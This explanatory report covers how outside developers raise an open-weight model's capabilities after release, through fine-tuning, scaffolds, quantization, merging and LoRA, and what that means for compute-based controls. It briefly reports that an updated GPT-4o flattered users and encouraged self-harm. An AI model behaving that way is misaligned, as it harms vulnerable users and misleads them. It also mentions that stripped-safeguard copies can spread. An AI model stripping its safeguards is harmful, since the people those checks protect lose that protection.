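# How Much Outside Developers Add to an Open-Weight AI Model After Its Release

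## Open weights, outside improvements and the public capability floor

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Meta, with its Llama models, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all released open-weight language models. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. They stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can change or withdraw a closed model after launch. People outside the company can train an open-weight model further, connect it to other software or shrink it to fit a cheaper machine, so what it can do a year after release depends partly on them.

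### What a developer publishes

Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is recorded as a number called a weight, or parameter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the network works through examples during training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. After training, the weights hold what the network has learned. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

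Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Most leading developers withhold the data and code, but outsiders can still do a great deal without them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers whose experiments needed access to weights and found researchers fine-tuning models, compressing them, combining them and continuing their initial training. In 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send inputs and read outputs.

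A parent model is the set of released weights from which someone makes a new version. The new version is a derivative, whether its maker fine-tuned, further trained, compressed or merged the weights. A derivative can itself become a parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions.

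### Why published weights stay published

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

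On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, recommend that states without a leading AI developer keep lawful copies of open weights and machines to run them. They see this as a hedge because the government of the country that produced a model could not switch those copies off.

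Hosting sites can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licences are similarly weak. Some require a separate agreement above a certain revenue or forbid particular uses, and Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. They may restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation, but the model runs whether or not the user complies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

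### Before release and after it

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, which takes moderate amounts of computing and a lot of human labour. Developers do much of this refining before release, so the released model may already contain gains that outsiders would otherwise have found.

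Anyone who has a model's weights can keep improving it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call any technique that improves a model after its initial training a post-training enhancement. They relied on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. In their sample, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of initial training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. These estimates exclude salaries, which for a small team could easily exceed the cost of compute.

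Outside developers have five main ways to add to a model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of data, such as solved programming problems. Tools and scaffolds extend the model without changing its weights. Tools include search engines and calculators, while a scaffold is a program that stores notes, feeds results back to the model and prompts it to act again. Repeated attempts can help because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a user can generate many answers and choose one by majority vote or with a second model as judge. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which lets the model fit into less memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. Merging combines the weights of several models, typically ones derived from the same original model, into a single new set without further training.

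Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all produce derivatives, new model files that people can post and researchers can count. A scaffold or voting scheme doesn't change the weights, so a count of derivatives misses it. Scaffolds and repeated attempts also work on closed models, as long as the provider allows them.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is an ordinary example of a release that others adapted. The family appeared in February 2026 with official instructions for running it. Quantized copies for local machines also circulated, including some from the MLX Community, a group that converts open models for Apple computers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes this as evidence that meaningful access to open models is no longer limited to organisations with powerful computers. A quantized copy rarely answers better than the original, but it may run on a machine that could not hold the original,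 so whether it counts as a gain depends on what one measures.

### The public capability floor

A useful quantity to measure is the public capability floor: the best score that anyone can reach on a given task at date *t* with budget *B*, using public weights and public methods. In symbols:

F(t, B) = the maximum of S(m, e), over every model *m* and enhancement *e* that are public by date *t* and together cost no more than *B*

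Here S(m, e) is the score of model *m* with enhancement *e*, where *e* may be a combination of techniques or nothing at all. The quantity is a maximum, but it is a floor in the sense that anyone with the budget and skill to follow published instructions can reach at least this score. People with private data or unpublished methods can score higher. The frontier is the best score of any model at the same date, open or closed; the public frontier counts only models on sale. According to *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average since January 2026.

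The floor depends heavily on the budget, which has to cover any extra training as well as running the model on the task. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise, and they conclude that the misuse risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

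If a company spends $1 million on further training and publishes the result, everyone else can download it for free and pay only to run it. The public capability floor may therefore rise for users who could never have afforded the training. Harmful changes can spread the same way. Tse and colleagues warn that one person who removes a model's safeguards and shares the copy can make it available to many users.

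The public capability floor can rise because a developer publishes a better model, or because outsiders improve one that is already public. Scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, help to separate the two. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% when the British and American government testing institutes tested it in July 2026, while the best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%. If an outside team had then raised the older model's score to 30%, that would have been a large gain for that model, but the floor would have stayed at K3's level, except for people who could afford to run the older model and not K3.

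### Three meanings of growth

"Growth after release" can mean three things, which a hypothetical example can distinguish. A model solves 40 of 100 test problems on its release day, at a cost of $10 a problem.

1. The best score rises. A year later someone publishes a scaffold with which the model solves 55 problems. The floor has risen at any budget that covers the scaffold's running cost.
2. The same score costs less. A quantized copy still solves 40 problems, now at $1 each. The top of the curve has not moved, but the smallest budget that buys a score of 40 has fallen by nine-tenths.
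3. More people can reach the score. Someone packages the model as a program that installs with a few clicks. Neither the score nor the price has changed, and people without an engineer's training can now get the 40.

A single technique can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. Repeated attempts raise the best score but make each answer more expensive, while quantization lowers the cost but may also lower the score. The relevant meaning also depends on who would misuse the model. A well-funded state group can pay whatever the best score costs, so the first meaning matters most for that threat. Fraud by large numbers of amateurs depends much more on the other two.

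Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. These figures include the effect of newer, more efficient models, so they overstate how much outside developers reduce the cost of running an existing one. As evidence of access, Gomes cites Ollama and LM Studio, two free programs for running quantized models on ordinary computers, away from the cloud and any monitoring there. This shows that people can run models this way, but not how many reach a given score by doing so.

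### Why this matters for controls on chips

Much of the policy for managing advanced AI works through hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that cutting-edge systems need a great deal of computing power, that officials can count and track chips because they are physical goods, and that the chip supply chain has a few bottlenecks. The largest data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers through satellite images and permits. The biggest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws 1,246 megawatts. Ownership is also concentrated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China.

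The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that such rules apply to training and place no obligation on inference, the running of a finished model, although repeated sampling, scaffolds and compression all add capability at that stage. Outsiders can write a scaffold or quantize a model without a computing cluster large enough to spot by satellite. Similarly, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that US chip export controls constrain what Chinese developers can build but do not stop the open-weight models those developers publish from spreading worldwide.

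Some later improvements do need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Fine-tuning a model of that scale with 1% of its original compute would take 5 × 10^24 operations, which is half the EU threshold and far more than a hobbyist could run.

Chip controls imposed after a release also have some effect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that wide deployment takes a lot of compute in total, even when it is spread across many owners, so scarcer chips would limit how many copies people can run at once. Scarcity could also raise the price of renting the machines that a model like Kimi K3 requires. But controls cannot delete the weights or affect the gaming cards already in people's homes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to US export restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which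 the government had largely abandoned by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software. The comparison fits small models better than large ones, because encryption never needed a data center.

### The estimating task

An estimate of how much a particular model will improve starts with its score at release. If that first test understates what the model can already do, the shortfall will later be mistaken for improvement. The next step is to estimate what each kind of enhancement adds and costs, preferably in a common unit such as the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Gains reported in research papers need to be checked against what outside developers have built, which takes some sorting, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025. The separate gains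 are then combined, though they seldom simply add up, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. The last steps are to project the combined gain to a later date, at each budget of interest, and to compare the result with the frontier and the best other open-weight models of that date.

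## Measuring a gain and converting it into training compute

A modified model's score on a test, such as 50%, shows a gain only when compared with the parent model's score under the same conditions. Both models need the same scaffold, the same compute budget, and questions that were in neither model's training data.

### A fair baseline

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well AI models work without supervision, ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pre-trained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts and used a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step, which raised the score to 38%.

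That is an improvement of 33 points over the raw model. METR's own work added 8 points to the released model's score, but the difference was not statistically significant, since the scores before and after that work each had a margin of about 6 points either way. The raw model's 5% is probably too low as well, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for it.

Growth after release should be measured from the best version that the developer published. Makers of open-weight models often publish both a raw "base" model and a finished one that follows instructions. An outside team that trains the base model should still compare its result with the finished one, because anyone could download that on the first day. The two models being compared must also share the same pre-trained model. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its study because OpenAI had probably built it on a different pre-trained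 model, so a difference in score could have come from something other than post-training.

The parent also needs a competent scaffold. In AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, two open-source scaffolds popular at the time, the same model did noticeably worse than in METR's own simple one. If evaluators test the parent in an off-the-shelf scaffold and the derivative in a carefully tuned one, they may credit the new weights with a gain that came from the scaffold. METR (2024) advises evaluators to improve their set-up on a separate development set of tasks before they measure anything on the test set. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds a pilot study, a search for gross failures that the evaluators can fix, and a rule that researchers report negative results too. For tests of agents, NAAIMES (2026), a network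 of government AI institutes, also calls for care with the scaffold's design and with the sandbox, the sealed-off computer on which the agent works.

A better prompt takes almost no compute, so it belongs in the baseline. The newsletter *To Train or To Game* discusses an experiment in which AI agents trained other models. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples, so training added about 5 points beyond what better prompting achieved.

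An apparent gain from prompting can come from how the experiment happened to be set up. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) tested whether written "skills" that GPT-4o had distilled from demonstrations helped open-weight models call software functions. The skills seemed to help at first. When the researchers balanced the pool of demonstrations and repeated the process with three random selections, the average effect was negative for the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the result varied by 31.7 points from one selection to another.

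Evaluators should also fix how much text the model may generate, because otherwise an enhancement can score higher simply by using more. METR allowed 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per task, which it meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use, and its agents' scores had levelled off by then. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that elaborate published agents did not outperform plain alternatives, such as asking the model again after a failure, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which explores partial solutions as branches of a tree, cost over 50 times as much as retrying with a little more randomness each time.

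Whether a model shows any gain can depend on how many attempts it gets. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of chess games and then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training algorithm updates it towards the attempts that score well. After RL, the models solved many more chess puzzles on a single attempt. But when each model had 16 attempts and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right, RL added little to the larger models' scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. A user who can easily sample and check 16 answers would therefore gain much less from this RL than the single-attempt score suggests.

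Finally, the test questions have to be new to the model. METR used tasks that it had kept out of its own development work and believed to be absent from the pre-training data, and it dropped some that failed this condition. This is harder to ensure for derivatives of open-weight models. A team that fine-tunes a model a year after a benchmark appeared online may unknowingly train on the benchmark's questions or paraphrases of them, which raises the derivative's score but not the parent's.

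### From points to compute

Even a clean gain of 10 points is hard to interpret, because 10 points on a test of competition mathematics and 10 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas proposed training compute as the common unit in December 2023, since more training compute reliably makes models better at many things. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

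1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide: CEG = *C′/C*.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40, and a scaffold raises this to 50. If a model without the scaffold would need 5 × 10^24 operations to score 50, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The procedure assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer chooses the mix of model size and training data that performs best for a given amount of compute.

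The third step causes nearly all the difficulty, because hardly anyone trains a second, much larger model just to find *C′*. Davidson and colleagues estimated *C′* from published scores in two ways.

One method gives a lower bound on the CEG. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it, the CEG must exceed the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training Toolformer took 1.5 × 10^22 operations and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, so the CEG on those tests is above 20. The true figure could be much higher, since no larger model was available for comparison.

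The other way fits a line, on the assumption that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by *k* adds *d* points, and the enhancement adds *g* points, then:

CEG = *k*^(*g*/*d*)

The paper applies this to verifiers, models that rate candidate answers so that a user can submit the best one. Researchers at OpenAI had trained one verifier on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, and another on human judgements of every step in the solution. Step-by-step checking raised the score by about 8 points. With verifiers trained on final answers, a model with about 200 times more pre-training compute had scored 72%, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. The gain from step-by-step checking is therefore equivalent to an estimated 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pre-training compute.

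For the LATS agent, the paper uses HotpotQA, a question-answering test on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, although OpenAI has not published the figure for either model. LATS scored 71, against 32 for the earlier ReAct agent, a gain of 39 points, so the CEG is 10^(39/15), or about 400. The researchers call this estimate very uncertain because the line is based on two data points. The gain is also more than twice the 15-point gap between those points, whereas the verifier's 8-point gain fell within the observed 20-point range. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points on this test, the same calculation would have given about 90, and a lead of 12 points would have given about 1,800.

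Because the gain is in the exponent, a weak baseline inflates the result more after conversion than before. METR noted that OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the score by about 25 points, roughly as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Suppose, for illustration, that this switch is equivalent to ten times the training compute. METR's own 8-point gain then converts to 10^(8/25), a CEG of about 2. The 33 points between the raw model and the best agent convert to 10^(33/25), or about 21.

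### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. The table gives most of their estimates. The one-off cost is the compute for fine-tuning as a share of the model's original training compute. The last column shows how many times more compute each answer takes.

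| Enhancement | CEG | One-off cost | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use several tools | above 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | about 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | above 43 on one text-prediction test, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
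| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on one language test, lower on others | none | 5–50× |
| Chain of thought: prompting for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 on several tests | none | 10× |
| LATS agent on HumanEval | above 10 | none | about 80× |
| Verifier that picks among 100 answers | above 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Verifier trained on each step | about 8 on maths | about 0.001% | 1× |
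| AlphaCode's rules for choosing programs | about 6 on coding | about 0.45% | under 2× |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on scientific papers | about 5 on science, above 67 on maths | about 10% | 1× |
| Orca: fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | above 22 on coding | about 0.04% | 1× |
| InstructGPT: training to follow instructions | above 3,900 on human preference, none on many language tests | about 0.31% | 1× |

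In a summary for Epoch AI's website, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at a factor of 5 to 30. Minerva had the highest one-off cost, at 10% of training compute. These costs leave out labour, which matters most for the step-by-step verifier. Its fine-tuning took about a thousandth of a percent of the original compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours even at five seconds a step.

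Two of the larger entries are probably too high. InstructGPT's 3,900 is based on how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what it was trained to optimise. The LATS figure comes from comparing GPT-3.5 running the agent with GPT-4 given a basic prompt. *AI Agents That Matter* suggests that simple retries would have closed much of that gap with a fraction of the 80-fold increase in inference compute.

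These numbers are also dated, because they come mainly from GPT-3, PaLM and other models of 2020 to 2023, which often had no instruction training or practice in step-by-step reasoning. A finished open-weight model downloaded in 2026 already includes the gain from instruction training, so adding up the 2023 figures would badly overstate what outside developers can still add.

### Where the conversion breaks

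Estimates from a fitted line can be very misleading, as they were for Minerva. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, processed to better preserve mathematical notation. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, a set of competition problems, so the gain was equivalent to at least 67 times the training compute. The fitted line put it at 1,700 times, or 1,200,000 times with majority voting added.

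The CEG of 1,200,000 can't be taken literally. By the paper's own method of counting, the smallest PaLM took about 4 × 10^22 operations to train. Multiplying this by 1,200,000 gives roughly 4.5 × 10^28, about 90 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Davidson and colleagues call some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line doesn't capture how scores rise. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the same enhancements had a CEG of only 5 or 6. Extra training compute probably raised PaLM's score on MATH very little, which makes *d* small and *g*/*d* enormous. A high CEG can therefore mean that an enhancement is powerful, or only that general training does little to improve that particular skill.

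The parents may also have had an inefficient design. Google undertrained the largest PaLM for its size, so it scored lower than a better-planned model would have with the same compute, which made enhancements to smaller PaLMs look better. Chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on several tests with PaLM. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, which were probably less undertrained, and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. The new tests involved less mathematics, which probably explains part of the drop. On an eighth test, AQuA, the line gave a CEG of 0.05, although the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. Without the prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the line sloped downward and gave no sensible *C′*.

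This is apparently a common problem with base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that their scores often fail to rise steadily with training compute, while the best scores that models reach after post-training rise much more consistently. An estimator could read *C′* off the post-training curve, but that curve already includes other people's enhancements, so the result would be the gain over what good post-training normally achieves. That may be the more useful number for a finished open-weight model.

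Gains also change with scale, and when they do, two reasonable definitions of the CEG give different values. Suppose a baseline model scores 40 at 10^24 operations and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement raises the score to 50 at the same compute, and enhanced models gain 15 points for every tenfold increase. Under the first definition, the CEG is 10, because the baseline needs 10^25 operations to match the enhanced model's score of 50. Under the second, it is about 4.6, because an enhanced model needs only about 2.2 × 10^23 operations to match the baseline's score of 40.

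*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) deals with this by treating the CEG as a function of compute. If method A′ with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches method A with compute *C*, then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. The paper compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy accuracy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. These small experiments tested a change to pre-training, but post-training gains can depend on scale too. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, models that had seen more pre-training data improved faster with each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a check on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. An RL gain measured on a small or lightly trained parent could therefore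 understate the gain for a larger or more heavily trained one.

The CEG also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers whose training compute grows every year and which use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The CEG of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Anyone tracking outside improvements to open models has to name the parent model and keep it fixed, because derivatives that look steadily better against a 2023 model may have gained nothing on other models of their own year.

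Selection pushes the figures up. Researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the method look good. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both habits, and they normally keep the highest CEG among the pairs of models available for a benchmark. Their lower bounds understate the gains, so the typical figure may not be too high, but the largest ones probably are.

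Some tasks have no *C′* because a language model without a scaffold can't run code, keep notes between sessions or operate laboratory equipment, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for most agents. They suggest comparing scaffolds on the same agent tasks, which METR's results make possible.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the objection further and argues that RL and training on human feedback are not really quantifiable as efficiency. But a small model with this training can match a larger one without it, and we can calculate the ratio of their training compute. This works only if the larger model can reach the same score. On difficult mathematics or long programming tasks, it may never do so within any realistic training run, and the objection seems right in those cases.

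### Why a CEG of 5 is not five times the training

Five times more pre-training compute tends to make a model better at most things, but an enhancement with a CEG of 5 has matched that improvement on one benchmark and may have done nothing elsewhere. Toolformer is the clearest case. Its fine-tuning was equivalent to more than 20 times the compute on factual questions and about 7 times on another set of questions, but it did not significantly improve translation, even though the model had a translation system among its tools.

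*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It reports that basic skills, such as combining two facts from a text, are hard to teach in a short post-training stage if the model didn't learn them in pre-training. Fine-tuning all the weights worked only when it lasted about as long as the original training, which made it effectively more pre-training. On this account, post-training builds on skills the model already has, so an outsider who fine-tunes an open model for one benchmark doesn't give it the broad base of skills that a model trained with five times the compute would have.

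People who quote the figure can easily omit this qualification. The UK AISI protocol, for example, says that elicitation techniques can bring improvements comparable to five to twenty times more training compute. That is a fair summary of the 2023 survey, but the range describes single techniques on benchmarks where they worked. It would be a mistake to multiply a model's training compute by 20 and assume that the model matches others trained with that much compute in general ability.

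Distillation trains one model on a stronger model's outputs. Orca's CEG of about 10 came from fine-tuning on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it excludes the compute used to train those teachers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the idea of effective compute partly breaks down here, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't open up a higher one. This limits what distillation can do at the frontier, but it can still raise the public capability floor if the teacher is a closed model that is ahead of every open one.

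### What reasoning training is worth

Reasoning training is the most important enhancement since the 2023 survey. Developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then use RL to reward correct answers, so that the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. OpenAI introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain as a CEG.

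Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pre-training compute, which suits test scores better than a straight line because they can't rise past 100%. It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

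The figure combines the effects of better training and more computing per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI treats as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and a further 10 to 20 times more with extended reasoning switched on. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning. If the total gain is tenfold and the two halves multiply, each is about threefold. A user who can't pay for the longer answers would get a gain closer to threefold than tenfold.

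Reasoning training also helps on a wider range of tasks than most of the 2023 enhancements did. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. Gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and close to zero on a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help in ordinary work.

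The tenfold figure is a rough estimate. The companies don't say which model they built each reasoning model on, and one of Epoch AI's pairs, GPT-4o and o3, may be wrong. Some models' training data may have included the test questions. Epoch AI also ignored other improvements in method between the models on its curve, which could make the estimate too low.

Epoch AI's September 2025 article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* expresses the same estimate in dollars. It assumes that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance, cutting the cost of the final training run from $202 million to $22 million. These figures exclude the experiments needed to reach that result, which can cost more than the run itself.

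The one-off compute for an enhancement has not stayed small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reported that the compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold within months, between o1 and o3, and that at this pace it would soon rival the largest training runs. The 2023 survey could ignore the one-off compute because adding 1% to training compute hardly changes the total, but it is now too large to leave out. If reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training did, it doubles the total, so a CEG of 10 becomes a gain of 5 per unit of training compute.

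There is still no comparable estimate for open-weight models. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit a curve for Alibaba's Qwen or for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek comparison is also flawed because the company had partly distilled its ordinary model, V3, from an earlier version of its reasoning model, R1, so the baseline already included some of the gain being measured. In its later review, Epoch AI lists only three estimates of post-training gains of any kind: the 2023 survey, its own figure for reasoning, and an informal, unexplained guess by Anthropic of threefold a year.

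Controlled experiments would help most, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues for the whole subject. Davidson and colleagues had already proposed taking a single family of models, trained compute-optimally at several sizes, and comparing them with and without the enhancement on benchmarks that the researchers name in advance. The chess study comes fairly close. It tested 36 combinations of pre-training and RL amounts, but its largest model had only 1 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

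## Fine-tuning on a small budget

Fine-tuning is usually the cheapest way to change a model's weights. Someone who rents a few graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, can often finish a training run within a day. Choosing a model to start from, collecting good examples and testing the result fairly usually take longer than the run.

### Parent, examples and tests

Many open-weight models are too large for a small team to fine-tune. At 16 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would occupy 5.6 terabytes and fill the memory of 70 H100s. Small teams mostly work with models of about 1 to 32 billion weights. The licence also matters to anyone who plans to publish or sell the fine-tuned model. Lambert lists Qwen, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow modification and resale.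 Llama 4's licence requires derivatives to carry "Llama" in their names.

A training example usually pairs a prompt with a good response. For a coding agent, the response is a trajectory, meaning the sequence of commands, edits and reasoning that leads to a finished change. People can write examples, collect them from existing sources or generate them with a stronger model.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified for its held-out tests. This benchmark contains 500 real problem reports from popular Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes the project's own tests. Before any training run, the researchers set aside 100 tasks for checking progress and kept the other 400 for the final score. They also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark.

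One training run is rarely enough to establish a gain, because results vary by chance. In *SERA*, a paper on coding models from the Allen Institute for AI, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 78 experiments three times with different random seeds. The typical standard deviation between repeats was 1.2 points, and they estimate that reliably detecting a 1-point gain takes about 15 runs. Reported gains from new coding-agent methods are typically 1 to 3 points, and many come from a single run.

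### Training all the weights or a small add-on

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For every weight, training also stores a gradient, which indicates how to change that weight, and two running averages based on past gradients. In a common set-up, the weight and these three values take 12 bytes in total. A parent model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 384 gigabytes, or five H100s, not counting the memory for the training text.

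LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by freezing the parent and training a small correction to it. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, a grid of numbers with *d_out* rows and *d_in* columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here *B* has *d_out* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *d_in* columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank *r* is small, often between 8 and 64. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together have *r* × (*d_out* + *d_in*) numbers, compared with *d_out* × *d_in* in *W*.

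LoRA trains a small correction to a weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, a matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns holds 12.8 million weights, while its rank-32 correction has 32 × 7,168 = 229,376 numbers. Correcting the four attention matrices in each of the model's 28 layers takes about 20 million trainable numbers, or 0.27% of its 7.6 billion weights. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement on four pairs of models, each made up of a parent and a version that others had trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Corrections of 0.27% to 0.49% of the parent's size, trained to copy the RL model's behaviour on 100 problems, matched the RL model's scores on two maths tests.

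QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, much as people do to run models at home, but keeps the add-on at higher precision. This shrinks a 32-billion-weight parent model from 64 gigabytes to 16, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card with a little room left for short training examples.

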